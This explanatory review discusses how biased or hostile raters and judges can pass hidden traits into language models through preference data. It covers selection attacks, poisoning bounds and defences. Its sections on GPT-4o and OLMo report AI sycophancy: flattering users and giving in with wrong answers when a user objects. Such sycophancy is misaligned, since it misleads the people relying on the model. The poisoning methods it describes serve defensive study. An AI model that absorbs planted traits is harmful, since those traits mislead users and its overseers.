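A hostile rater who can choose which pairs to rate can steer a policy even further, like the teacher who can specify a cut-off with two examples. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used a known method to select 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in a public preference dataset without changing any labels. Depending on the selection, DPO on these pairs made models more sycophantic or more malicious than DPO on random pairs did. A choice of 25,000 pairs from 740,000 can carry 158,000 bits, or about 6 bits per selected pair, while a label carries at most one.

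### Labels on number lists

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether labels can pass on a trait unrelated to the rated text. A student model wrote lists of numbers, and a copy of the same model, instructed to love a particular animal, acted as the judge and supplied the preferences. The researchers trained one student on these labels and another on the same labels swapped. They then asked both students 50 differently worded questions about which of five animals was their favourite.

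The table shows how often the student with the original labels gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the student with swapped labels did. If the labels had no effect, the figure would be around 50%.

| Training | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| SFT on the preferred lists | 70% | 96% | 84% |
| DPO, with a judge that picks between two lists when asked | 0% | 12% | 34% |

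The size of the shift also varied with the animal and the training method. On the paper's scale, the two students trained with DPO differed by 13.3 for cats and 13.2 for lions, but by only 1.4 for pandas. With SFT, the differences were between 1.2 and 2.3. For all three animals, a second round of training increased the effect with SFT and reduced it with DPO.

The bottom row of the table matters most for ordinary practice. The labels in the first two rows came from the judge's internal probabilities for each list. When the researchers instead asked the judge which of two lists it preferred, the effect reversed for all three animals. A judge both trained to love the animal and given the instruction did better with lions (84%) and pandas (62%) but not with cats (2%). The study is good evidence that labels can carry an unrelated bias, but weak evidence that a judge's ordinary verdicts do.

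Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as carrying one bit per comparison, but each pair consisted of the best and worst of five lists, chosen using the judge's probabilities. This choice has 20 possible outcomes and can carry up to 4.3 bits. DPO used up to 30,000 such pairs, and naming one of five animals takes only 2.3 bits, so a lack of capacity does not explain the weak results for pandas.

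### Four conditions for transfer under GRPO

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) looked for the same effect in standard GRPO. Two small student models, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge that favoured one animal scored their output. A twin of each student trained under a judge that favoured another animal. Kim and Choi measured how far each student's preference between the two animals moved apart from its twin's.

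They found an effect in 17 of 46 valid settings, always in the judges' direction. The statistical threshold was meant to keep false positives to about 5% of the findings, and one more setting narrowly missed it. The shifts in the 17 settings were small, with the ratio of the two animal names' probabilities differing between the twins by about 2% to 18%.

The judge gave each output a detailed score, so these rewards were not binary. But in the two settings where Kim and Choi replaced the scores with ranks, they detected no change in the effect. A ranking of eight outputs can carry at most 15.3 bits, or just under 2 bits per output.

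They explain the results by four conditions, all of which must hold for a trait to show up in what the student says:

1. Emission: the trait must affect the judge's scores by more than the scores vary between versions of a judge with the same trait. With invented words, for example, judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name.
2. Absorption: the outputs that the trait favours must be ones that move this particular student towards the trait when training reinforces them.
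3. Transfer: these small movements must add up over the whole of training, even though the policy and its outputs keep changing.
4. Behaviour: the change must reach the words that the student would use in an answer.

Most settings did not meet the last condition. In the twelve settings where Kim and Choi sampled answers, the student's choice of animal changed in only two, and with twelve tests, both changes could be due to chance. They also tried judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. In six of twelve settings, the twins still differed at the end of training, but in two of these six the students had moved away from their judges' preferences. The choices implied by the students' answer probabilities moved towards the judge's preference by at most one percentage point.

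None of the 46 settings met the threshold when the judge came from the other student's model family. None of the 16 tests with larger judges met it either, including those with judges from the student's own family. The judges from the other family still showed emission in 45 settings, but the trait affected their scores for different outputs, so absorption failed. A smaller effect may have gone undetected.

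A judge from another model family does not reliably protect the policy, however. Hu and colleagues used one model to select pairs, and training on those pairs also changed unrelated models. The pairs came from ordinary conversations, which may contain more associations shared across models than lists of numbers do. When Hu and colleagues changed the training method, the student picked up traits from data that had previously had little effect, so a null result with one method may not hold for another.

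### How many comparisons can force a chosen policy

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) prove bounds on the number of comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset to produce a chosen policy. They do not count how many existing labels the attacker would have to flip. They assume that the attacker knows everything about the learner and can construct pairs of answers that differ in any desired way, and that the policy scores answers by a weighted sum of known features.

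If the attacker supplies all the data and the learner uses DPO, the upper and lower bounds match at about

3.6 λ (D − s)²

comparisons. D is the distance between the target's weights and the base policy's, s is the error the attacker will tolerate, and λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the weights near those of the base policy. If the tolerance is small, doubling the distance roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

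The formula doesn't include the number of bits needed to describe the target, because the attacker, like a teacher, conveys the target by choosing the answers. In the paper's constructions, the added comparisons are all copies of one pair. The pair indicates which direction to move the policy, and repeating it adds weight.

Nika and colleagues prove that an attacker can succeed with a number of comparisons that grows in proportion to n, the number of honest comparisons already in the dataset. This suggests that honest data dilutes an attack, but the result is an upper bound, so an attacker may need fewer. Their lower bound for DPO subtracts n, because the existing data might already favour the target, so it guarantees no minimum for a large dataset. The bounds also suggest that DPO resists distant targets better than training with a reward model does. These results describe how the difficulty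 of an attack grows, but they can't tell us how many comparisons a real attack would take, because nobody can construct answers to a language model's prompts with exactly the required features.

### Flattery without an attacker

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy, and the results of its other tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial seemed to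 like it.

OpenAI was less certain about the cause. It believed the thumbs reward and other changes, including those involving memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. It also thought user feedback had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account describes a training run with the other changes but without the thumbs reward, so we don't know how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

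OpenAI's small trials also measured success by thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users reward flattery, a trial that counts their thumbs ratings will favour flattery, just as training on those ratings does.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, provide controlled evidence from a different model, OLMo 3 7B. They asked it factual questions that it could answer correctly, then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

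A simple rule set the label in about half of the training pairs: the answer from a large Qwen model always beat the answer from a small one. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they reversed every label, it gave in 0.6% of the time. A single binary decision about which model's answers should win therefore almost entirely determined how often OLMo gave in, much as one rating set the language of every answer in the earlier example.

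The pairs looked harmless. Only 4% came from conversations with more than one turn, and only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact. On average, the preferred answers agreed with users no more than the rejected ones did. The effect needed at least 75,000 pairs to reach full strength, and it persisted after the removal of the 60,000 pairs that a detection method ranked as most responsible. As with the cookery labels, the effect seems to have built up from small contributions by many pairs.

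### Limiting and checking each rater's influence

One defence is to limit how much any rater can change the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters with an example of two raters. We can imagine that one values only brevity and the other only warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both qualities, while answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total value of 1 against 3/4. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's total falls to 1/2 and B wins. The first rater gains 1/4 and the second loses 1/2. In the worst case, one strategic rater can make the policy produced by an existing method almost arbitrarily bad, however many other raters are honest.

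One remedy is to estimate the weight each rater gives to each feature, then use the median weight for each feature. Suppose five raters give warmth weights of 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5. If the second rater reports −100 instead, the average falls from 1.22 to −19, but the median stays at 1.2. Raters have little to gain from lying under this method, provided they rate enough varied examples and the available policies can combine the features freely.

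Without such conditions, any method that gives k raters no reason at all to lie may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average value. A median can also fail to reflect the views of a sincere minority, and it gives no protection if one person controls most of the accounts. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove these guarantees but do not test them on language models.

Several independent judges dilute a bias that only one of them has. Suppose the biased cookery rater and two raters who have no preference about the turn of phrase decide by majority vote. The biased vote decides the result only when the other two disagree, half the time, so the 52-to-48 split becomes 51 to 49. The information about the bias falls to about a quarter of its previous value, and in the example the odds of flattery rise by a factor of 7.4 instead of 55.

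Kim and Choi came close to testing this defence when they gave both twins the average of their two judges' scores. The difference between the twins disappeared in both settings they tried. This confirms that the difference had come from the judges, but both twins could still have absorbed something from each judge, because they received the same rewards. Blank and colleagues diversified the answers instead of the judges. When GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers from the outputs of 23 models, training increased sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full dataset did.

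Control runs with a different judge can reveal what passed through the channel, though they don't limit it. Both studies of unrelated text relied on controls. In Kim and Choi's experiments, the movement the twins shared varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the part due to the trait, so a before-and-after comparison of one student could easily have missed the trait. The experiments needed 8 to 28 pairs of runs per setting, which would be very expensive with a large model. A control also cannot reveal a bias that both judges share.

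Measuring emission and absorption before training takes fewer resources. In Kim and Choi's twelve settings with rude, harsh or persuasive judges, the three with the least favourable absorption showed no transfer. The other nine began to move in the predicted direction, although two later reversed. A developer could use such measurements to reject a judge, but would first have to think of the trait to test for.

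Audits on topics unrelated to the rated ones have the same limitation. The researchers who trained students on number lists found the effect because they knew to ask about animals. An auditor of the cookery labels who didn't know about the phrase could count 1,000 different features. The biased feature would be about four standard deviations from an even split, while the most extreme unbiased feature would typically be about 3.4 away. The audit might find the biased feature, but only by examining all 10,000 labels.

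Hu and colleagues tested SALVE, a method that doesn't require the auditor to guess the trait. It keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for the instruction that would best account for the training data. It first finds a set of numbers that works in place of an instruction, then has the model put those numbers into words and keeps the wording that fits the data best. When the training data were number lists written by models that favored a particular animal, 18 of 20 recovered instructions named the right animal.

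They also ran SALVE on the preference pairs selected to promote sycophancy or malice. For almost every model, at least one of three attempts recovered an instruction that clearly described the trait, while random pairs almost always gave generic instructions. The recovered text can include made-up details, such as a warning about carbohydrates in an instruction about flattery. Hu and colleagues have so far tested the method only on datasets deliberately built to contain a hidden trait, not on an accidental bias like the one in OLMo's training data.
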